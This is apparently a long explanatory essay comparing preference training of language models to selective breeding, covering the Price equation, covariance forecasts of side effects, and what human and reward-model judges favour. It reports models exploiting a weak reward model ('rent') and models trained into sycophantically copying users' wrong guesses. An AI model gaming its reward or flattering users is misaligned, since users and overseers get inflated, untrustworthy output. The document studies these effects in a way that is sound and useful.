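The Price equation holds for any update, because every update has some ω and the equation only relates that ω to the change in the trait. It would hold even if a programming error had reversed the sign of the reward, or if the developers had trained the model on cookery books. Soubki and colleagues accordingly describe it as an accounting mechanism. In their experiments the two sides agreed closely, which shows that one can estimate the covariance from a sample of responses. This agreement is weaker evidence about why the trait changed. The covariance also includes luck. If the best of the eight responses that the model samples for a prompt happens to be long, training may favour length on that prompt for that reason alone.

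The formula for π_λ uses only the starting policy and the reward, so it makes a prediction that can turn out wrong. Training may stop long before it reaches the optimum, and in Wang and colleagues' runs the shift in behaviour levelled off at about half of what 1/τ implied. They point out that the covariance rule can still hold with a different multiplier. If every step scales each response's probability exponentially with its reward, a trait moves by roughly the learning rate times Cov(z, r) per step, so early in training the size of the shift depends on the number of steps rather than on τ.

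Both versions assume that a response's probability depends only on its own reward and the rescaling, but gradient descent does not work that way.

### Responses that nobody sampled

Because a language model computes every response's probability from the same parameters, a change made for one response affects others. The gradient of a response's log-probability lists how fast it rises as each parameter increases. Write g(u) for the gradient of a sampled response u. If training rewards u, it adds a small multiple η of g(u) to the parameters, and for any other response o

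change in log π(o) ≈ η × ⟨g(o), g(u)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the inner product is positive, rewarding u also makes o more likely. If training penalizes u, the effect on o reverses.

Suppose the four responses come from a model with two parameters. Increasing the first makes every safe response more likely, and increasing the second makes every original response more likely. Each entry of a response's gradient is then 1 if the response has the corresponding feature and 0 if it doesn't, minus that feature's current average (0.5 or 0.4). The model happens to sample only response A, and training rewards it with η = 0.1.

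| Response | Gradient | Inner product with A's gradient | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe, plain | (0.5, −0.4) | 0.41 | +4% |
| B: safe, original | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.01 | About 0 |
| C: unsafe, plain | (−0.5, −0.4) | −0.09 | −1% |
| D: unsafe, original | (−0.5, 0.6) | −0.49 | −5% |

Nobody scored B or D, yet D loses the most, because it differs from A in both respects, and B loses nothing. If training had only raised A and shrunk the rest to make room, B, C and D would each have lost just under 3%.

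Real networks behave similarly. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) trained a handwritten-digit classifier for one step on an image of a 4. The classifier then gave the label 4 a higher probability when shown a 9, but its output for a 0 hardly changed. Ren splits the influence of one example on another into the gap between the model's output and the training target, the similarity of the two examples measured by their gradients, and a factor that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

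The same analysis applies to language models. Ren fine-tuned models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and tracked the probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Rewordings of a training answer first became more likely, then less likely as probability shifted to the exact wording. Scrambled versions of the answer became less likely from the start. Answers to other questions in the training set kept becoming more likely, even on prompts where they made no sense. Ren suggests this may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases from the answer to another.

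Penalizing one word can also make other, unpenalized words less likely. Imagine four possible next words with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 14% and 1%, each with a separate adjustable score. A gradient step of size 1 that pushes down only the last word raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The probabilities become 69%, 20%, 10% and 0.2%. Only the most likely word becomes more likely, and the two middle words become less likely even though they were not penalized. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why too much DPO can make even the preferred responses less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to the directions in which the training loss curves most sharply.

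How much this matters depends on how similar the good and bad responses are. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models to act as agents that carry out household tasks in a text world or shop on a simulated website. The models' internal representations of successful and failed attempts were very similar. When training made the failures less likely, it also made some of the successes less likely, and the average log-probability of correct attempts fell. The researchers then added a term to the training objective to separate the representations of good and bad attempts. One Llama model, which had collapsed to a success rate of 0%, reached 80% with the extra term. This supports their explanation that the similarity caused the problem, although the term could also have helped by stabilizing training in some other way.

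The Price equation still holds, since ω includes every change in probability, whatever caused it. But training on one response can also change the probability of others, which undermines a forecast that treats responses as independent of one another.

### What is the population?

So far the population has been the responses to a prompt. With this choice, inheritance is exact and researchers can draw as many members as they like, but the members aren't independent.

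One could also treat the parameters as the evolving thing. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, does this for a wide range of algorithms. He starts with a population of parameter vectors, each with its own weight, and derives from the Price equation

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is the average parameter vector, and f, the force, is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. M, the metric, rescales the step in each direction. The term b covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In Lande's equation, M is a covariance matrix and f is the selection gradient. As the population shrinks to a single vector, the regression slopes in f become ordinary gradients. In plain gradient descent, M has the same constant for every parameter and no covariances.

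The two-parameter model shows the effect of that difference. Its gradient of average reward is (0.25, −0.10). The second entry is negative because, in the starting policy, making original responses rarer also makes unsafe ones rarer. So gradient descent lowers the originality parameter, although the judge gives no weight to originality. At first it loses 0.68 points of originality for every point of safety gained, whereas the exponential reweighting loses 0.40. With a KL penalty the extra loss is temporary, because the originality parameter is back at its starting value at the optimum, but a run that stops early may keep some of the loss.

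Other optimizers use other metrics. The natural gradient, developed by Shun-ichi Amari, measures the length of a step by how far it moves the probability distribution. In the example, it doesn't change the originality parameter, and it restores the ratio of 0.40. Adam adjusts the step for each parameter separately and doesn't generally make this correction. How closely training resembles selection therefore depends partly on the optimizer.

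Frank argues that the difference between a real population and a single vector is one of interpretation, since a covariance matrix is mathematically just a metric. The algebra is right, but the metric of gradient descent is less useful for predicting side effects because it describes parameters, whereas Lande's G describes traits that people care about. Predicting a change in warmth still requires finding out how warmth depends on billions of parameters.

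Candidate models are a third possible population. Developers train several versions, test them and continue from the one with the best results. This is the closest match to a breeder choosing among puppies, and the members are separate individuals. But there may be only a handful, so chance has a large effect, as it may have had in the Russian foxes. If the version they choose also happens to be the most talkative, models trained from it may be talkative too.

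### The argument over the analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare training with natural selection. They note that evolution selected people for reproduction, but people still invented contraception. They expect training to be similarly bad at producing the goals its designers want. One reply is that selective breeding, which made dogs quite friendly, is a fairer comparison, because developers choose both the standard for selection and the situations in which the model learns, much as breeders do.

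Some critics think breeding is a poor comparison too. A breeder must wait for a useful variant to appear, but gradient descent computes how to change every parameter at each step. Breeders also act on genes, which influence behaviour only through growth and learning, while training adjusts the parameters that produce the behaviour directly. On this view, developers should be able to correct an unwanted habit much more precisely than a breeder could. Language models can also represent complicated ideas, such as what a user would want, that no breeder could put into a dog's genome.

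Defenders of the comparison answer that repeatedly making small random changes and keeping the better ones amounts, on average, to a small step up the gradient. The equivalence is approximate because the noise and step sizes differ. A deeper objection is that a real population would probably split into separate lineages in a space with as many dimensions as a neural network has parameters, whereas a model in training remains a single point.

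The critics are right about the mechanism, but precise control over a model's parameters does not give precise control over its behaviour. For example, the gradient step on response A changed D more than it changed A. Reinforcement learning also depends on variation, as breeding does, because it can only score responses that the model produces. If every response to a prompt gets the same score, GRPO has nothing to select.

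Frank's paper can't settle the dispute, because he describes his law as a mathematical structure that underlies learning and selection, not as an empirical hypothesis. A structure that fits nearly every learning algorithm can't show that a particular one will respond to selection as a cattle herd does. The covariance formulas do carry over for the average traits of responses, with the reservations about shared parameters, but applying findings about livestock to language models requires separate evidence. Rauw and colleagues blamed limited energy for much of the harm in farm animals. The only comparable limit on a paragraph is its length, so there is no general reason to expect the side effects of preference training to be mostly bad. In the four-response example, training with the same judge would have raised originality if the starting probabilities of A and B had been swapped.

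## Can the side effects be forecast?

The covariance formulas assume that training changes the probability of each response separately. That assumption fails in a real network, where responses share parameters, and only training runs can show how much the error matters. Several groups compared the formulas with training runs in 2026. Some calculated a side effect after it had happened, and others committed to a forecast before training began.

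### Accounting for a change afterwards

Soubki and colleagues started with a simulation small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Some responses also had a trait that did not affect the reward, and the researchers could make it more common among either the good responses or the bad ones. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when it was more common among good responses and became rarer when it was more common among bad ones, although the reward was identical in every run. The covariances added up to the change in the trait, as they must. Nobody can list all the responses of a real model, so the team also estimated the covariances from samples. With 64 or more samples per update, the estimated total was off by at most about half a percentage point.

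They then trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a user's guess at the answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. Only correct answers earned a reward, whether or not they matched the guess. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

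To measure how much the guesses swayed a model, the researchers showed it 512 new questions, each with two different wrong guesses. The model's score was how much more often it chose a wrong option when the user suggested that option than when the user suggested another. A model that ignores the user scores 0, and one that always copies the user scores 1.

Models trained with guesses that were right 10% or 25% of the time scored close to 0, as did the control models. With more reliable guesses, some runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong guess: one of three runs at 50%, two of three at 75% and two of three at 90%. The threshold makes sense because a blind choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying the user is better than choosing blindly only if the user is right more often than that.

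Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking because the reward depended only on correctness. The label fits their simulation better, because there the trait had no effect on the reward. If users are right 90% of the time, copying them is a good way to earn the reward, so training selects for copying fairly directly. The covariances still tracked the change in the score: averaged over the runs in each condition, their sum was within 0.016 of the measured change.

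The third experiment tracked traits inside a Qwen model with two billion parameters, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. The researchers trained the model for 20 steps on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. Before training, they picked the five features most strongly associated with correct answers, the five most strongly associated with wrong answers, and five with no association. They trained only the layers above the one they were measuring, so a given text always produced the same feature values. For the ten features associated with right or wrong answers, the estimated and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

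Training all the layers brought back the transmission term. For the features associated with correct answers, it was on average about 55% as large as the observed change. One of these features declined even though training selected for it, which shows how misleading a trend can be. Over the first three steps, selection raised the feature's average by about 0.10, because responses that contained it became more likely. But the same text produced less of the feature than before, which lowered the average by about 0.15.

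These calculations explain changes from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next only after the fact, because the weights in the covariance are known only after each update. Part of the third experiment came close to a forecast, however, because the features' correlations with correctness, measured before training, generally predicted the direction in which the features moved. Most of that movement was over after three to five steps, while the model's accuracy continued to improve. The arithmetic runs are less encouraging, because runs with the same starting model, the same reward and equally reliable guesses had opposite outcomes. A calculation from the starting point alone would have given the same forecast for all of them.

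### Forecasting an edit to a reward model

Developers who find that a model has picked up a bad habit often edit the reward model and train again. Wang and colleagues tried to forecast what such an edit would do. Their covariance predictor follows from the formulas for one training step and for the KL-penalized optimum:

change in a trait ≈ κ × Cov(trait, new score − old score)

Researchers can sample responses from the current policy, score them with the old and new reward models, and compute the covariance within each prompt. The multiplier κ represents how far training moves the policy.

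A second method predicts side effects from how much each feature affects the reward model's score. To measure the counterfactual effect of headers, one deletes the headers from each response, leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and scores it again. The average drop in score is the effect. The method then multiplies the changes in these effects by the variances and covariances of the features, just as Lande's equation multiplies selection gradients by the G matrix.

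The two predictors can disagree. Suppose a model has four equally likely responses to a prompt. Two have 100 words and two have 200, and one of each length has headers. An edit to the scoring adds 1 point to the short response with headers and 2 points to the long one. Deleting the headers removes these gains, so headers now add 1.5 more points on average than before. The predictor that uses this average forecasts no change in length, because headers and length are uncorrelated here. The covariance predictor correctly forecasts longer responses, because the long response with headers gained the most, which makes the covariance between length and the change in score 12.5 words.

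The experiment required models that already had habits worth correcting. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) had trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters against a small reward model for 600 steps. They defined "rent" as the difference between the small reward model's score and a "gold" reward, the average of two larger reward models' scores. By the end of training, 41% of the gain in score was rent. The new study used six such policies as parent models. A typical response from these policies had about 16 headers and bold phrases combined, and about as many list markers.

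Wang and colleagues then made eight edited reward models, each with known changes to the reward for certain features. They paired responses with copies that lacked one feature, and changed how strongly the reward model should prefer the original. For instance, if the old model scored the two equally, raising the feature's reward by 4 points changed the target probability that the original wins from 50% to 98%. The eight models covered every combination of a higher or lower reward for headers and bold type, for list markers, and for closing summaries. Half also had a higher reward for lists of resources. The researchers retrained a ninth model, the placebo, in the same way but kept the old rewards.

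The researchers trained each of the six parents for another 200 steps with each of the nine reward models separately, for a total of 54 runs. They computed every forecast before the first run, using 16 responses to each of 200 prompts. They then compared each edited run with the placebo run from the same parent.

Two edits were excluded under a rule fixed in advance because responses grew so much that 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit. Both edits raised the reward for summaries and lowered the reward for headers. The other six edits, each with forecasts for four features, gave 24 forecasts. Of these, 20 had the same sign at all six parents, and both predictors got the direction of all 20 right by steps 160 to 200. The covariance predictor forecast the sizes of the changes more accurately.

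| Trait | Explained by the covariance predictor | Explained by the price predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold type | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

In this table, 100% means a perfect forecast and 0% means one no better than forecasting no change. Nearly all of the price predictor's disadvantage comes from length, which has no price because it cannbe deleted separately from the rest of a response. As in the invented example, when an edit raised the price of headers, the long responses that contained them gained the most.

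These percentages somewhat overstate how well both methods forecast, because the researchers fitted κ to the results, separately for each trait. The forecasts made in advance therefore covered the directions and relative sizes of the changes but not their overall scale. The fitted values of κ were 41 to 49, far below the 200 that the formula for the optimum gives. Still, using a single κ for all three traits left the covariance predictor at 82%. Excluding the two runaway edits didn't favour it either, since including them leaves it at 83% and lowers the price predictor to 15%.

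The price predictor did better in one comparison, which left out length, added summaries and resource lists, and used a single κ. It explained 69%, while the covariance predictor explained 38%. Wang and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they attribute the result to resource lists, which were so rare that they responded much less than the other features. With a separate κ for each feature, the covariance predictor was slightly ahead again, at 81% to 75%.

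The experiment also produced a correlated response like those seen in breeding. Headers and list markers tend to occur in the same responses. Early in training, increasing the reward for headers raised the number of list markers by 0.27 standard deviations, but increasing the reward for list markers lowered the number of headers by 0.12. A single covariance can't produce opposite signs. Bohren and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in animals, but the cause seems to be different here. The reward model gives less for an extra piece of formatting when a response already has a lot, so list markers partly replace headers. Both effects had faded by step 200.

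#### Real upgrades and a different algorithm

Artificially changing the reward is a convenient test, but in practice developers are more likely to replace a reward model with a better one. Wang and colleagues switched three of the parents to reward models trained on more data or built on a different base model. This time they reused the values of κ from the earlier runs, so nothing was fitted afterwards. The covariance predictor got all seven stable directions right and explained 66% of the change at step 200. When they later added the other three parents, it explained 74%. The largest error was in the number of headers under a Llama reward model, which rose about three times as much as forecast.

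All three upgrades made responses longer and more heavily formatted, as forecast, but the gold reward still rose. A better reward model can evidently strengthen a tendency that looks like a flaw.

The forecast also worked when the researchers repeated the six edits on three parent models with GRPO and rescaled the scores in the covariance as GRPO does. It predicted the right direction for all 22 stable changes and explained 75% of the movement, compared with 55% for the price predictor.

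### When the forecast goes out of date

With rent in place of the trait, the same covariance formula predicts how much an edit will increase or reduce exploitation of the reward model, and nobody has to guess which features the policy will exploit. The table lists the six edits from most to least forecast rent. The last two columns give the actual difference in rent from the placebo, in standard deviations.

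| Price of headers | Price of list markers | Price of summaries | Rent at steps 20–30 | Rent at steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | Higher | +0.023 | +0.070 |
| Higher | Lower | Lower | +0.024 | +0.100 |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Higher | Higher | Lower | −0.006 | +0.160 |
| Lower | Lower | Lower | −0.008 | +0.106 |
| Lower | Higher | Lower | −0.029 | +0.232 |

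After 20 to 30 steps, the predicted order of the edits is right except for the first two, which are practically tied. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely, is 0.94. By steps 160 to 200 it is −0.77, and the edit that had looked best is now the worst. The forecasts for formatting and length are still good, so the failure is specific to rent.

A short trial run wouldn't have helped, because the actual ranking at step 25 was as misleading as the forecast about the ranking at step 200. The early differences were also tiny compared with the later ones. The forecast correctly ranked the first effects of the edits, but those effects mattered little by the end.

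Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation after seeing the results. The traits they had counted don't explain the late rise in rent, which averaged 0.118 standard deviations over the six edits. The changes in formatting, summaries, resource lists and length should have lowered rent slightly. Rent was correlated with how far each policy had moved from its parent, as measured by KL divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The policies that moved furthest were the two whose reward models gave less reward for headers. Their use of headers initially fell about as fast as forecast, but by step 200 it had fallen two to three times as much as forecast. The group therefore proposed that reducing the reward for something a policy produces in large amounts moves the policy so far from its starting point that the original covariance no longer applies.

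Neither the spread of the reward scores nor the choice of algorithm explains the reversal. Some edited reward models gave more widely spread scores than others, which makes training move faster. But in a repeat on three parents with the spread equalized, the forecast was perfect early on (1.00) and the ranking still reversed (−0.60). It also reversed under GRPO, from 0.89 to −0.83.

The real upgrades are consistent with the proposed reason, but three upgrades are only weak evidence. None of them lowered the price of headers, and their ranking by rent was the same at step 200 as at the start.

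A more direct test gave a mixed result. The researchers increased the reward for formatting in one reward model and reduced it by the same amount in another, then trained three parent models on each for 400 steps at three values of the KL coefficient. As predicted, the policies moved further with the reduced reward in all nine comparisons. The proposed explanation also required the gold reward to fall as the policies moved further, but it did not do so consistently. The loss of formatting clearly exceeded the forecast only at the largest KL coefficient.

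When the group recomputed the covariance at step 400, it found that the incentives themselves had changed. At the largest KL coefficient, the pressure to remove formatting had doubled since the start. At the middle one, it had changed sign, and the reward model with the lower price now favoured formatting relative to the placebo. The group doesn't know why. It recommends repeating the calculation at a checkpoint and being suspicious of the original forecast once a policy has moved far from its starting point.

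The researchers also used the covariance to rank 13 earlier remedies for rent, including audits by a stronger judge and penalties on length. The correlation with their actual effects was 0.97 at step 100. However, the researchers already knew the outcomes when they designed this calculation, and it ranked the remedies by gold reward much less accurately (0.40).

### Forecasting several rounds of selection

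A procedure closer to breeding produced longer-range forecasts. In July 2026, a researcher fine-tuned two models, with four and seven billion parameters, to have an unusual disposition, such as a taste for risky gambles. Each model then went through rounds of selection. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept its top two, and the model was trained on those. The researcher scored how strongly the model still showed the disposition on new prompts, from 0 to 1.

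Two quantities predict what the judge will keep. Spread is the disposition's standard deviation across the six answers, and agreement is its correlation with the judge's preferences.

average of kept answers − average of all answers ≈ spread × agreement

If the answers to a prompt have a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should show the disposition 0.15 (0.3 × 0.5) more strongly than the full set. This calculation uses the breeders' formula for a correlated response, assuming perfect inheritance and omitting the selection intensity. The omission changes the forecast little, because keeping the best two of six answers gives an intensity of about 0.95 if the judge's scores follow a bell curve.

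Over 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement matched the actual differences with an R² of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This match is still partly built into the calculation, because the agreement comes from the judge's scores for the same answers. The model might not have learned what the judge selected, so inheritance has to be tested separately. Predicting that the model's next average would equal the average of the kept answers gave a typical error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change.

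The real forecast used only measurements from the first round. The researcher applied the rule repeatedly to predict each run's final value, with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 from assuming no change. Most of the movement happened in the first few rounds, which must have helped. The forecasts were worst when agreement changed along the way. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, some went up and others down, much like the arithmetic models that did or didn't learn to copy the user.

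If spread and agreement drive the change in disposition, altering either should redirect it. In one run, the answers had become too similar for the judge to choose between them, and the disposition had stopped changing. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the disposition began to move again in the direction the judge favored. In another run, the disposition had climbed almost to the top of the scale, and switching to a judge that always preferred the least risky answer reversed the trend. Both results matched the formula's predictions, though each intervention was a single experiment.

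### Other ways to forecast

DPO has no reward-model scores to compare, so any forecast has to come from the response pairs. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels recorded a model's internal activity on the chosen and the rejected response of each pair. They compared the direction of the difference with the directions in which the model represents values such as playfulness or caution. Ranking the values by how closely they matched the difference predicted which ones would become more or less prominent in Olmo 3 during DPO, with a Spearman correlation of 0.74.

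The method looks less reliable on a wider set of models. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes the results across several models and datasets as "somewhat inconclusive". Many of the 265 values it covers rise and fall with the model's general tendency to refuse requests, so a forecast could rank most of them well just by predicting whether the model will refuse more or less often. The method sometimes did better than such a forecast would.

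Another approach is to forecast the whole policy. Under the exponential formula for the KL-penalized optimum, adding two rewards multiplies their separate effects on each response's probability. Developers who already have a model trained on each reward can therefore combine the two models' probabilities to approximate a model trained on both. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) did this for many combinations of rewards. On mathematics problems with rewards for correctness and length, for example, the combined policy's accuracy and response length were close to those of the model trained on both rewards.

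Both of those traits were part of the reward, so the example doesn't test side effects. But it suggests a way to look for them, which is to sample responses from the combined policy and measure any other trait. Because the combined policy is built from trained models, the prediction also includes some of the effects of shared parameters that the covariance rule leaves out.

### Compared with forecasts in animals

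Breeders can usually predict the direction of a correlated response, but their predictions of its size often don't stay accurate for long. By that standard, the forecasts for formatting and length are good. Language models are easier to study than animals. Responses pass on their traits exactly, researchers can measure thousands of them in an afternoon, and, unlike breeders, they can start nine runs from the same parent with the same sequence of prompts.

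The main weakness is familiar, however. Wang and colleagues' advice to recompute at a checkpoint is much the same as Bohren and colleagues' conclusion about genetic covariances. It is far more practical here, since it takes only a new sample of responses and another round of scoring. (There is no sensible way to say which forecast lasts longer, because a training step is not equivalent to a generation of animals.)

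Chance matters in both fields too. Small populations undergo genetic drift, and training on small batches of sampled responses can make identical models diverge. Forecasts of the average over many runs may therefore be reliable even when a forecast for a single run is not, which is a problem for a developer who can afford only one run.

The studies that measured these covariances used language models with half a billion to seven billion parameters, and training lasted 20 to 400 steps after the first measurement, or a few rounds of selection. The strongest results concern traits that a program can count. Researchers can easily delete a header and see how the score changes, but they can't do the same with warmth or honesty, which have no markup to remove. The covariance predictor, however, would need only a reliable way to rate these traits in each response.

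## What do preference judgments select for?

A forecast based on covariance starts from a reward model's scores, which depend on judges' choices between pairs of responses. If developers knew which traits judges favor in those comparisons, they would know what they are selecting for before they train anything.

### Estimating a gradient from choices

Lande and Arnold regressed animals' survival on their measurements, and the same approach works for responses. For every pair, a researcher scores both responses on several traits, takes the differences and fits

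P(response 1 wins) = σ(β₁Δz₁ + β₂Δz₂ + …)

where Δz is the amount of a trait in response 1 minus the amount in response 2. Each coefficient is the effect of one trait on the log-odds of winning, with the other measured traits held constant. Anything the two responses share, such as the prompt, cancels out. The usual reward model applies the same σ to a difference in scores, so the coefficients are also in reward points. If the judges' choices give lists a coefficient of 0.5, a reward model that learned those choices perfectly would add half a point for each extra list.

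Suppose judges care only about useful facts, and the answer with one more fact wins 75% of the time. In 80 of 100 pairs the longer answer has the extra fact, and in the other 20 the shorter one does. The longer answer then wins 60 of the 80 and 5 of the 20, or 65 in all. A regression on length alone, with the longer answer coded as 1, gives length a coefficient of ln(65/35), or 0.62. If we include facts, the two groups of pairs give two equations:

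β_length + β_facts = ln(75/25) = 1.10

β_length − β_facts = ln(25/75) = −1.10

So β_facts is 1.10 and β_length is zero. Length only looked favoured because longer answers usually contained more.

This correction depends on the 20 exceptional pairs, and real data may have hardly any. In the human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better output was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, so the researchers inverted the lengths and collected new judgments. If quality adds Q to the better output's win rate and length adds L, the win rate is 0.5 + Q + L before the inversion and 0.5 + Q − L after it, so L is half the drop. As the paper acknowledges, this still doesn't isolate a bias towards length. One likely reason is that shortening an answer can also remove substance.

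Length can also strongly affect which options reward models prefer without explaining their accuracy. For the reward models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), each extra token (a word or part of one) raised an option's odds of being chosen by 7 to 15% on a test of utilitarian judgments. Yet their estimated accuracy on options of equal length was within three percentage points of their overall accuracy.

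### What judges favour

Early studies tested traits that researchers had thought of in advance. According to a review in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), people tend to prefer longer responses. A sycophancy study by Sharma and colleagues, first released in 2023, found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people chose. Single traits often have limited influence on people's choices, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found for length, sentiment and politeness. But a weak preference can still have a large effect after training. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards longer responses in the data.

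Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for traits without choosing them beforehand. They converted each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then broke the difference into 32 features, of which about four were active in a typical pair, and a language model described each feature. The researchers regressed people's choices on the features, holding the difference in word count constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers.

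The table gives some of the resulting changes in win rate, in percentage points. LMArena is a public site where visitors compare models' answers, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. For PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators had conversations about values.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
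| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

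These features partly account for the choices, achieving about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. As a check, the researchers compared the features with written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had given for their choices. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

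The coefficients describe particular prompts and judges and may not apply elsewhere. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the −34. Movva and colleagues found that the responses brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. A reward model trained on these choices might still penalize mentions of sustainability where they are relevant. Other preferences reverse between datasets. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance and stressed harms, whereas Community Alignment annotators disliked them.

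A dataset also can't show a preference about something that doesn't vary between its responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, but PRISM drew its responses from 21 different models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values. As a result, PRISM's pairs differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, and Community Alignment's pairs differed mostly in content.

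Public arenas rank language models with a similar regression. Each model gets a rating s, and the probability that model A beats model B is σ(s_A − s_B). A style-adjusted ranking adds terms for differences in length or formatting, so that a model gets no credit for wordiness alone. *Reward Bias Substitution* presents evidence that controlling for length substantially reorders the ranking. The adjustment may go too far when longer answers are better. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's arena, warns that style is hard to separate from what users genuinely prefer. It adds that a fast answer may seem more reliable, an effect that analyzing the text could not detect.

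### Typicality bias

Do people prefer text simply because it is conventional? Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like what is familiar and to trust what is easy to read. Their model of the reward is

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y) + noise

where r_true is the response's real usefulness and π₀(y) is its probability under a base model, which is higher for more typical text. If α is positive, judges prefer the more typical of two equally useful responses.

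To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took the 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, and fit a regression to predict which response people had rated more helpful from the difference in average log-probability per token. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and added correctness as a second variable, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

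Zhang and colleagues also used five smaller base models to measure how often the preferred response was the more probable one in four other datasets. The rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance, and was lowest for people's judgments of summaries. They did not hold correctness constant in this check, and GPT-4 had supplied the judgments in one of the datasets.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence that typical responses win more often, but weaker evidence that people like typicality for its own sake. People may prefer the clearer of two equally correct answers, and clear writing may also be more typical. The regression did not control for clarity or length, so it has the same weakness as the regression on length alone. Why typical responses win matters less for side effects, because training on these judgments would favour typical text either way.

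The units also differ, because the reward formula uses the log-probability of the whole response and the regression used the average per token. For a response of 200 tokens, an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to a weight of about 0.003 on the total log-probability, so putting 0.57 straight into the formula would greatly overstate the effect.

The closest study to a replication used language models as judges instead of people. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) took two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training and asked every version which of two short stories was better. They then regressed the choices on how predictable the stories were, controlling for length. If training on preference data makes models favor typical text, their preference for predictable stories should have grown during training. No trained model's preference for the more predictable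 story exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point, although with only ten writing prompts the data can't rule out an increase of 2.7 points on an average pair.

OLMo-2's base model already leaned slightly towards predictable stories. For a gap of 0.4 nats per token, it leaned by about 2 points, whereas the HelpSteer estimate implies about 6 for human raters. The comparison is rough because one task involved stories and the other involved answers to all sorts of requests. The researchers also asked which story was more creative, but that question worked badly. One trained Zephyr judge preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time. A direct test of typicality bias would need human judges and pairs matched on more than correctness.

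### What the reward model learns

A reward model may not reproduce the judgments it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) proposes three measures of the difference. Feature imprint is the effect of a feature on the reward model's score with other features held fixed, estimated by a regression with a separate intercept for each prompt. Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. Alignment robustness measures whether the reward model still agrees with people when the responses are rewritten in a different tone.

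They applied these measures to two small open reward models, an earlier one trained on other data and a later one trained on the same data plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 19 features in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs. Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model's agreement with annotators rose from 57% to 74%, leaving a resistance of 26%. In 8% of pairs, the earlier model agreed with the annotators but the later one didn't. Rewriting a sample of responses lowered agreement to 71%.

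Some of the resistance may come from poor labels. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the annotators' on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong. Either the annotators' choices on those latter pairs were doubtful or the models made the same mistake.

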